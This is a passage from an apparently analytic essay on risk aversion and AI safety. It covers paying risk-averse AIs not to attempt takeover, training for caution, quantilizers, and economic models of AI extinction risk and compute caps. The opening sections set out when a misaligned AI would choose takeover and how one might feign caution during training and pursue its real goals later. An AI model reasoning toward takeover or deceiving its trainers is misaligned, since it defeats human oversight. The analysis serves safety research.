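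The payment formula has no solution if $s$ is at least as large as $p$. An AI that is 99 percent sure of being paid and 98 percent sure of a successful takeover would cooperate for $460. If it were 99 percent sure of both, no payment would be enough. Although a CARA agent has little use for more money, it still values more certainty, like the agent that never stops testing its program.

Forethought concedes that the scheme fails for AIs this powerful. It hopes that developers can first make deals with weaker AIs, including the same AI at an earlier stage of training, and pay them to reveal their real goals and help align their successors. An AI also has less reason to attempt a takeover if it has savings to lose. If it has $800 that it is sure to keep unless a takeover attempt fails, its utility is already 0.9997, so it will attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above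 99.97 percent.

Taking over could also appeal to a cautious AI as a way to remove uncertainty. Suppose the AI cares about the number of paperclips in the world, which human activity changes unpredictably. Forethought adds the same random disturbance $Y$ to every outcome except a successful takeover, which it assumes yields 1,000 extra paperclips. With $M=\mathrm{E}(e^{-\alpha Y})$, the condition for cooperating becomes

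$$0.49+0.51e^{-\alpha x}<0.5+\frac{0.5e^{-1000\alpha}}{M}.$$

Without the disturbance, $M$ is 1 and the AI needs enough money for 392.95 paperclips. With it, enough money for 393.18 is sufficient, however large $M$ becomes. The disturbance hardly matters because it makes a failed takeover worse in the same proportion as it makes cooperation worse. For this reasoning to hold, $p$ must still exceed $s$.

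### Whether such an AI would be useful and stay risk-averse

An AI that is cautious about its own money need not be cautious with its employer's. Companies pay traders bonuses so that they will take risks with a fund that they wouldn't take with their savings, and Forethought suggests doing the same with AIs. If $Y$ is the employer's profit, the AI's pay could be

$$P=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1-\beta Y),$$

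which makes its utility exactly $\beta Y$. Take $\alpha=0.01$ and a $\beta$ of 0.9 per million dollars. The AI then earns $60 for a profit of half a million and $230 for a profit of a million. A sure half million and an even chance of a million or nothing give it the same expected utility, so it acts as if it were risk-neutral about profits. Forethought derives a payment rule of this kind for use in training, where the pay depends on the reward that the AI earns.

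A clever AI might decide that preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe is foolish, and stop being risk-averse. Forethought replies that CARA gives it no inconsistency to correct. It satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and it withstands an argument that undermines many other kinds of risk aversion. Some agents refuse a favourable bet once but would accept a thousand independent copies of it, and could conclude from this that they should accept each one. A CARA agent refuses a bet $X$ when $\mathrm{E}(e^{-\alpha X})>1$. For $n$ independent copies, the same quantity is

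$$\left[\mathrm{E}(e^{-\alpha X})\right]^n ,$$

which is also greater than 1, so the agent refuses the series too. The argument removes one reason for an AI to revise its preferences. It doesn't show that a preference learned in training will survive further training.

CARA utility also has no lower limit. At $\alpha=0.01$, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of it outweighs any possible gain. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the goal of maximising human welfare. An AI with both might refuse a very beneficial instruction, or do something drastic, to avoid a tiny risk of a terrible future. Forethought prefers goals built around following instructions within set rules.

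### Objections to the proposal

Critics doubt that developers could instil the preference reliably. A misaligned AI that understood its training could choose cautiously during training and pursue its real goals later. Forethought answers that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can deceive anyone, and that it is compatible with many different goals, so even an AI that cares about paperclips could be risk-averse about them. Both points are conjectures about how training will turn out.

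Some critics think it might be better for misaligned AIs to gamble. A reckless AI may attempt a takeover early and fail, which would give people striking evidence of the danger, while a cautious one may take payments until it is strong enough to be almost certain of winning. The proposal's defenders reply that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, and that people can get evidence more safely by giving an AI money and watching what it buys. A failed takeover would probably convince more people than a strange purchase, but waiting for an AI to attempt one means accepting the risk that it succeeds.

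Another criticism is that the developers might break their promise or cut off the AI's money in any given month, which becomes likely over enough years. A single escape attempt could then look safer to the AI than indefinite cooperation. Defenders reply that at $\alpha=0.01$ the AI cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day it would earn $400 in 40 days, too short a time for a small monthly risk to matter much.

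Some work, such as AI safety research, is hard to check. If people pay for whatever research convinces them, an AI can earn as much from persuasive work as from good work. Forethought suggests delaying payment until people can judge the work. With a five-year delay, the $394 becomes about $633, provided the AI still thinks payment is likely enough.

Outsiders could also try to hire the AI. Forethought argues that they usually couldn't outbid its developers, because an AI that thinks the developers are 51 percent likely to pay and a rival 50 percent likely would prefer an offer of $394 from the developers to an offer of the universe from the rival. By the same arithmetic, a rival whom the AI trusted slightly more than the developers could outbid them with only a few hundred dollars.

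### Risk attitudes of current models

Language models have some risk aversion even without training intended to produce it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that newer models are mostly closer to risk-neutral. They offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (here, points in a game) and an even chance of 20 or nothing, which is worth 10 on average, and measured the sure amount at which each model switched. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they classify as risk-neutral.

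*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) treats such regularities as stable traits of each model. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that newer models calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on how someone words the question.

Larger stakes made the leading models more cautious. In gambles that paid 50 percent more or less than their average, Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of the average for certainty when the average was $10, and about 15 percent when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8 percent. Their caution still grew much more slowly than it would under CARA, where an agent with $\alpha=0.01$ would give up about 1 percent at $10 and 49 percent at $10,000. Fitting the CARA formula to Opus 5's choices gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.04 at $10 and 0.00000013 at $10 million. With the second value, the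 payment in Forethought's example would be about $30 million.

In one scenario about the AI's own freedom to act, the models chose between making a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review and an even chance of making 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the gamble's average of 45 and preferred it to a sure 34. Opus 5 preferred even a sure 14, explaining that oversight catches errors it might not notice itself. Such explanations may not reflect what caused the choice. The benchmark also uses only even chances, so we can learn little from it about how models treat rare disasters.

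Other researchers have tried to train models to be risk-averse, but developers can feasibly train only on small gambles, while the choice that matters has enormous stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and tested it on hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", about 2 percent of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70 percent, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52 percent, and adjusting the model's internal activations to 39 percent. The improvement is large, but even the best method failed about 30 percent of the time, which is too often to rely on it as a safeguard.

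Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the intended character in a short text, including statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put the text in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy to respond like the first without it. In the usual question format, the two Gemma models learned the character far better than the two Qwen models. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by requiring a tool call or replacing percentages with words, the best Qwen versions chose correctly in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the benchmark's own questions. For Gemma, the older methods did as well or better.

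General ability hardly changed, but there were side effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference, and all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. If that preference extended to wages, deferred payment would become more expensive. At a discount rate of 50 percent a year instead of 10, the payment due after five years would rise from $633 to about $3,000.

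### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of agent in *Quantilizers* (2016). It starts from a baseline probability distribution $b$ over ordinary actions, such as the plans that human engineers would choose for the same job. The agent ranks these actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, keeps the top share $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to its baseline probability. With $q=0.01$, it chooses from the top 1% of the engineers' plans, whereas an ordinary maximiser would search for the single best plan, however strange.

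The agent doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm from action $a$, and let $S$ be the top share, which has total baseline probability $q$. The quantilizer picks each action in $S$ with probability $b(a)/q$, so its expected harm is

$$\sum_{a\in S}\frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

The inequality holds because adding the actions outside $S$ can only increase the sum. If one ordinary plan in 100,000 destroys a database, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has at most a one in 1,000 chance of destroying it. Likewise, if ordinary plans cost $3 on average, the quantilizer's plans cost at most $300 on average.

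CVaR limits reweighting in the same way, but shifts probability towards bad outcomes instead of promising actions. In the worst case, the promising actions are also the most harmful, and their expected harm equals the average harm of the worst share $q$ of ordinary actions.

A smaller $q$ gives better plans but a looser guarantee. If the quality of ordinary plans follows a normal distribution, the top 10 percent average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1 percent 2.7 and the top 0.1 percent 3.4. Each tenfold cut in $q$ multiplies the bound on harm by ten but improves the average plan by less than the previous cut did.

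The guarantee is limited by how safe the baseline is. Plans that are ordinary when humans carry them out may do harm beyond what any engineer could cause if an AI carries them out faster or in many copies. If harm under the baseline has a tail so heavy that its average is infinite, the bound is also infinite.

Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual moves in a row, each with a baseline probability of one in 1,000. Ordinary behaviour leads to it once in a billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each move separately with $q=0.01$ could make each with a probability of one in ten, and so cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. If it quantilizes over whole plans instead, the probability is at most one in 10 million, but someone has to supply a realistic distribution of whole plans.

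### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to stop an agent from pursuing ever more certainty is to have it treat every probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested that people should disregard chances below one in 10,000. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, the agent that tests its program stops just after $300, because it then treats failure as impossible. It would also disregard a tiny chance of an enormous gain, which could otherwise dominate an expected-value calculation.

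The standard objection is that the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A 1 percent chance of losing a database is above the threshold, but if the agent lists the loss separately for each of 100 servers that might fail, each entry has a probability of 0.01 percent and the agent ignores the whole risk. The risks it ignores at each step also add up over a long run without checks.

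The rule can even favour an option that is plainly worse. Suppose two plans are identical, except that the second saves a cent and has a one in 2,000 chance of deleting everything. The agent picks the second. Using small probabilities to break ties doesn't prevent this, because the one-cent saving means the plans aren't tied.

Applying the threshold to the total probability of disaster over the agent's whole period of work solves the problems of division and accumulation. The threshold then works much like the limit $\alpha$ in Telser's rule, but disasters below it are still ignored. It would also need to be low, because the disasters that justify a cap are often improbable.

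Giving full weight to small probabilities also creates a problem, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose an agent has a sure prize and is repeatedly offered an exchange that makes the prize ten times as large but reduces the chance of winning to 99 percent of what it was. An expected-value maximiser accepts every time, and after 1,000 exchanges its chance of winning anything is about 0.004 percent. To avoid this, an agent must at some point refuse an arbitrarily large gain because of a slightly lower chance, or have preferences that don't form a consistent ranking. A CARA agent with $\alpha=0.01$ refuses once the prize exceeds about $460. An agent that maximises expected value but ignores probabilities below 0.1 percent accepts 687 exchanges and refuses the next one.

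## How far to run a dangerous but productive AI

A society that runs a productive but dangerous AI makes a similar series of trades. Each extra year makes everyone richer but slightly lowers the chance that anyone survives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how many years an expected-utility maximiser would run the AI.

In the model, society runs the AI for $T$ years and then switches it off. Consumption per person grows at a rate $g$ while the AI runs, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, where $\delta$ is the yearly hazard of extinction. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume $c=c_0e^{gT}$ for ever. If being dead has a utility of zero, society maximises

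$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT}).$$

The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future multiply every option equally, so they don't affect the choice.

### When to switch it off

One more year of the AI brings a chance $\delta$ of losing everything that life is worth, $u(c)$. It also raises consumption by $gc$, and each extra unit of consumption adds $u'(c)$ to utility. Society should stop when the cost catches up with the benefit:

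$$\delta\,u(c)=g\,c\,u'(c)\quad\Rightarrow\quad v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing $u(c)$ by $u'(c)$ converts utility into money, and dividing by $c$ converts the money into years of consumption. Jones uses a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so $v$ is about 6 today.

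As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more, so $v$ rises until it reaches $g/\delta$. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, $\gamma$, also called relative risk aversion. With today's consumption as the unit and $v=6$ as the starting point, two standard cases are

$$u=6+\ln c,\quad v=6+\ln c\qquad(\gamma=1,\ \text{log utility}),$$

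$$u=7-\frac{1}{c},\quad v=7c-1\qquad(\gamma=2).$$

If the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should run it until $v$ reaches 10. With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With $\gamma=2$, consumption has to rise only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries about a 4 percent chance of extinction.

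If the yearly risk is 2 percent, $g/\delta$ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whether $\gamma$ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and the useful result is how much the answers differ.

A society that maximised expected consumption would never stop running the AI. With linear utility, $v$ is always 1, and expected consumption grows at $g-\delta$, or 9 percent a year, while the chance of survival falls towards zero. The uncapped agent with a small risk of failure at each step had the same problem.

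### A limit on total risk in the same model

Now let the floor be human survival and limit the shortfall probability to $\alpha$. The condition $1-e^{-\delta T}\le\alpha$ gives

$$T\le\frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{\delta}.$$

Telser's and Kataoka's rules both require running the AI up to the limit, because consumption rises with every year of use. Roy's rule minimises the risk, which means leaving the AI off.

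| Rule | Years at δ = 1% | Total risk | Rise in income | Years at δ = 2% | Total risk | Rise in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 40 | 33% | 55-fold | 0 | 0 | none |
| Utility with γ = 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 57% | 0 | 0 | none |
| Utility with γ = 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 27% | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1% limit on total risk | 1.0 | 1% | 11% | 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 5% limit on total risk | 5.1 | 5% | 67% | 2.6 | 5% | 29% |

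When $\delta$ doubles, the expected-utility answers change abruptly, while the safety-first answers halve. This matters because nobody knows $\delta$ to within a factor of two. If society believes the yearly risk is 1 percent when it is really 2, the log-utility planner runs a 55 percent risk of extinction and the planner with $\gamma=2$ runs an 8.6 percent risk, when both should have left the AI off. Under the 1 percent limit, the same mistake produces a risk of 2 percent.

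The comparison is a little unfair to expected utility, because a planner who is unsure about $\delta$ should average over its possible values. If $\delta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent, the log-utility planner runs the AI for about 7.5 years and the planner with $\gamma=2$ for 0.9 years, while the 1 percent limit allows 0.7 years. Averaging removes the jump but requires a probability for each value of $\delta$, which is also a guess.

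The safety-first limit also has a serious weakness because it doesn't depend on $g$. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, it allows the AI to run for half a year even though the gain isn't worth the danger. At 20 percent, it still allows 18 days, which means accepting a 1 percent chance of extinction to make everyone half a percent richer. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is twelve times the gain. So a limit on total risk should come with a separate test of whether the AI is worth running at all.

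Expected utility can go wrong in the other direction when the AI is fairly safe. With log utility and 10 percent growth, the total hazard that society accepts is $\delta T=1-60\delta$, which rises as the AI gets safer. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the planner runs the AI for 940 years and accepts a 61 percent chance of extinction. With $\gamma=2$, the total risk is at most 5.4 percent at any yearly risk, so over part of the range the planner behaves much like one with a 5 percent limit. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the planner with $\gamma=2$ runs the AI for 11.0 years, and the planner with the 5 percent limit runs it for 10.3.

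Both rules depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. Safety-first requires $\alpha$, and raising it from 1 to 5 percent multiplies the running time by five. Expected utility requires $\gamma$ and the starting value of life. Raising the starting value from 6 to 7 cuts the running time under log utility from 40 years to 30. Researchers can at least look for evidence about $\gamma$ and the value of life in wages for dangerous jobs, or in how people save and insure, though none of those choices involved the end of humanity.

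How long to run the AI also depends on whose utility counts. Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain. With $\gamma=2$ and a 1 percent yearly risk, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for 11.5 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to run it at all.

The period the limit covers is also arbitrary. A new government that disregarded past risks could apply a fresh 1 percent limit and run the AI for another year. After ten such governments, the total risk would be 9.6 percent. Expected-utility planning avoids this problem because the next government would find that $v$ had already reached $g/\delta$ and would leave the AI off.

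The simple model is too favourable to the AI because it omits growth without the AI and the option of pausing to reduce risk. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year even without the AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the later yearly risk by 5 or 10 percent of its value. The pause helps only when utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the reduction is 10 percent. A more risk-averse planner would run the AI so briefly that a slightly safer version isn't worth the wait.

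### When the AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society takes the extinction risk once, when it permanently adopts the AI, instead of every year. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. In addition to that mortality, society discounts the future at 1 percent a year, net of births. The planner accepts an AI that brings 10 percent growth if the chance of extinction is below a cutoff, which is 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9 percent with $\gamma=2$ and 1.9 percent with $\gamma=3$.

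Even infinite consumption hardly changes the last two figures. With $\gamma=2$, utility can never exceed 7, and people are already at 6. In these units, the future without AI is worth

$$\frac{7}{0.02}-\frac{1}{0.02+0.02}=325,$$

and a future of infinite consumption starting today is worth $7/0.02=350$. The planner should therefore accept a risk of at most $1-325/350$, or 7.1 percent.

If the AI also halves the death rate, the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, the good future is worth $7/0.015=467$, and the cutoff rises to 30 percent. With 10 percent growth instead of infinite consumption, the cutoff is 29 percent. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

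Discounting the future less strengthens this effect. In one of Jones's cases with infinite consumption, doing so lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if mortality halves. Part of the increase comes from counting a population that grows faster because fewer people die. Jones also considers a world with constant births and no discounting, where doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange for doubling lifespans.

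The analysis so far treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. A safety-first rule with human survival as its floor is the most extreme alternative, because it gives longer lives no weight in setting the limit.

### Bounded utility and infinite losses

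Growiec and Prettner (2026) find much lower tolerances for extinction risk than Jones does. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they compare a world that grows at 1.75 percent a year with one where an AI takes over the main decisions and either kills everyone at once or brings very fast growth. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts up to a 45 percent chance of extinction under log utility. That limit falls to 0.28 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5, and to about one in 87,000 at 2.

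Most of the gap comes from how life is valued. Jones adjusts each utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times subsistence. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption under log utility, 430 at a risk aversion of 1.5, and 47,000 at 2. The last two values are far above what people seem to pay for their own safety, so the tiny risk tolerances are weak evidence that society should refuse almost any risk.

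The method also breaks down in some of their calculations. At a risk aversion of 0.7, utility has no upper limit, and with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate the good future has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the future without AI also has infinite value, and expected utility can't rank the two.

Infinite losses cause the same problem. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how they arise with his dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width must be estimated from limited data. Averaging over the possible widths gives a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a fall in log consumption shrinks only as a power of the fall's size. For $\gamma>1$, the harm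 from such a fall grows exponentially with its size, faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite.

A simpler illustration has the same structure. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe leaves consumption at $2^{-n}$ of today's level with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n=1,2,3$ and so on. With $u(c)=-1/c$, the $n$th outcome has a utility of $-2^n$, so its contribution is

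$$10^{-6}\times2^{-n}\times(-2^n)=-10^{-6}.$$

Every $n$ contributes the same amount and there are infinitely many, so the sum is infinite, and it stays infinite even if the catastrophe becomes a thousand times rarer. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up nearly all its present consumption to make the worst futures slightly better. And if every available policy leaves some of this tail in place, they all have infinite expected losses, so the calculation can't rank them.

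One reply is to limit how bad an outcome can be. Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as people get poorer, and that once this value has a ceiling, heavy tails no longer produce infinite results. Weitzman's proof starts with a similar limit, tied to the value of a statistical life, and shows that the expected loss grows without bound as the limit is relaxed. Jones's model avoids the problem by giving extinction a utility of zero, so the most that people can lose is the value of being alive. But with $\gamma=2$, utility is negative when consumption is below a seventh of today's level, so a heavy tail of these worse-than-death futures would make the expected loss infinite again.

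The other reply is to limit the tail. William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions, and a modeller can avoid it by ruling out outcomes beyond some worst case. The answer may then depend heavily on where the modeller sets the worst case. With $\gamma=3$ in the illustration, $u(c)=-1/(2c^2)$. Moving the worst case from about a thousandth of today's consumption to about a millionth then multiplies the expected loss by 1,000, although the added outcomes have a combined probability of about one in a billion.

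A shortfall probability can't be infinite, so a safety-first rule still gives an answer when the tail is heavy. But it does so only because it leaves out how large a shortfall is, which matters a great deal if the tail consists of survivable disasters of very different sizes.

### Waiting for a safer system

Jones asks how long to run an AI whose yearly risk never changes. The model leaves out safety research, which Jones (2025) treats separately in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so it can't show whether society should wait for a safer system. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from the standpoint of people alive today. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for ageing, a condition that is otherwise fatal.

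The first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with a chance $x$ of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40\quad\Rightarrow\quad x<97\%.$$

If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent. These cutoffs are break-even points for average lifespan. Bostrom does not call them acceptable levels of risk, since it may be possible to wait for a safer launch.

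Let $m_0$ be the death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate after it, and suppose safety research lowers the launch risk $p$ at a constant proportional rate $\lambda$. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by $\lambda p$ per year, but in that time some people die who would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch. Expected lifespan is highest when the launch comes at

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\lambda}.$$

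With Bostrom's lifespans, $m_0$ is 1/40 and $m_1$ is 1/1400. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. Then $p^*$ is 19 percent, and the best delay is about nine years. If the risk fell by 90 percent a year, the best delay would be less than two years because the risk would soon be low. If it fell by 1 percent a year, waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay, so the launch should happen at once. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays at intermediate to slow rates of progress.

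Under a 1 percent limit on the launch risk, society would have to wait 37 years if that risk fell by 10 percent a year, and about 60 percent of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Whether this is the cautious choice depends on whose survival the limit is meant to protect. Waiting is far safer for humanity, but a person who is 70 today would almost certainly die before the launch.

Discounting future years generally lengthens the optimal wait before launch, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. Diminishing utility from extra years of life also lengthens it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they solve the easier problems. Under these assumptions, it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Basing the launch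 on test results can work better than fixing a date in advance, because developers can wait longer if the system keeps failing.

The main objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom deliberately sets their interests aside and leaves an analysis that includes them for future work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the result as a case for acceleration even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper examines one part of a more complicated ethical view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who gives future generations substantial weight has good reason to wait longer than these results suggest, provided that waiting makes extinction less likely.

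### How delay can add risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute that proviso. Their simplest model makes the hazard depend on the level of technology, $A$, for instance because the world has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses but not yet good defences. If technology advances at a speed $\dot A$, the total hazard is

$$H=\int\delta(A)\,dt=\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA .$$

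As in the earlier example of developers climbing ten steps of capability, developers who move faster spend less time at each dangerous level, while stopping partway makes catastrophe eventually certain.

Acceleration can't make humanity's long-run chances worse if the hazard never falls towards zero, because humanity is then doomed at any speed. If the hazard does eventually fall quickly enough, acceleration brings the safe period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it might fall because, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will give up a growing share of income for safety. With the best possible policy and $\gamma>1$, the hazard rises and then falls fast enough to leave a positive chance of surviving for ever.

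The benefit of acceleration may be small, however. In their simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival if the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology instead of having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard vary with the speed of progress as $\dot A^{\zeta}$. If policy and speed are both constant, the total hazard over a given stretch of technology is proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta-1}$. Doubling the speed halves the total when $\zeta=0$, leaves it unchanged when $\zeta=1$, and raises it by 41 percent when $\zeta=1.5$. Jones's model corresponds to $\zeta=1$, so the risk depends on how far society goes, regardless of speed.

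A planner who spends more on safety when progress is faster can change this. Once such spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as $\zeta<1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the hazard. In the simulation, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1.5$, so the condition holds for any $\zeta$ below 5. But the formula assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once. That may be true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

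A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Growth can therefore be too fast even for someone who cares only about survival.

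For a cap on AI, the most important assumption is that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of the pace of technology. The hazard is $A/(1+t)^2$. If $A$ grows as the square root of $1+t$, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If $A$ grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total is infinite and humanity can't survive. AI could resemble this case if capabilities advance faster while safety research, testing and legislation take as long as before. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a general halt to technology would be safe, but a much weaker reason to oppose slowing AI alone. Slowing AI raises total risk if AI would have removed other dangers soon enough, or if the delay leaves the world longer with systems that are already dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development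 Deadlines* (2026) studies the pace of AI when the productivity of safety research is uncertain.

All these models also take for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes of this literature. They assume a single planner too, but in practice several firms are racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each firm more resources always makes human-level AI arrive sooner in expectation, but raises the risk of doom on one side of a threshold and lowers it on the other. Limiting each firm's resources would therefore delay human-level AI but not necessarily make it safer.

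## Fixed limits and speed limits on compute

Two arguments lead to a government cap on every developer's compute. The safety-first argument is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to create superintelligence, so a ban on very large training runs keeps the chance of creating it small. The argument from expected payoffs is that a regulator who wants the benefits of AI may still choose a hard limit over a tax, because developers know more than the regulator does and bear only part of the harm.

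### Bans on large training runs

The most detailed ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could use no more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train them further.

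Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. Their cap is slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. They expect models under the cap to be safe with the algorithms of that time. They chose the $10^{22}$ threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Reaching it takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which together cost around half a million dollars. Reaching $10^{24}$ on the same chips would take two years. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses.

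Scher and colleagues use safety-first reasoning. They consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This suggests a Telser limit of 0.1 percent or less. But they don't state such a limit or estimate the chance that a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would produce superintelligence.

An invented example shows what such an estimate would involve. Let $K$ be the compute needed for superintelligence with today's algorithms, and suppose our beliefs about $\log_{10}K$ follow a bell curve with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that a cap of $10^c$ FLOP is high enough to allow superintelligence is then

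$$\Pr(K\le 10^c)=\Phi\left(\frac{c-27}{1.5}\right).$$

For a cap of $10^{24}$, this probability is 2.3 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would require a cap of about $3\times10^{23}$, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would require about $2\times10^{22}$. With a standard deviation of 2, the probability at $10^{24}$ would be 6.7 percent. No data show which bell curve is right, so choosing the cap would still require judgement even if the limit on the probability were precise.

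The $10^{24}$ figure predates this draft. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a treaty that would start with a worldwide moratorium on training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and regulation above $10^{21}$ FLOP. Member states would review the moratorium's threshold at least once a year. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same starting threshold for the moratorium.

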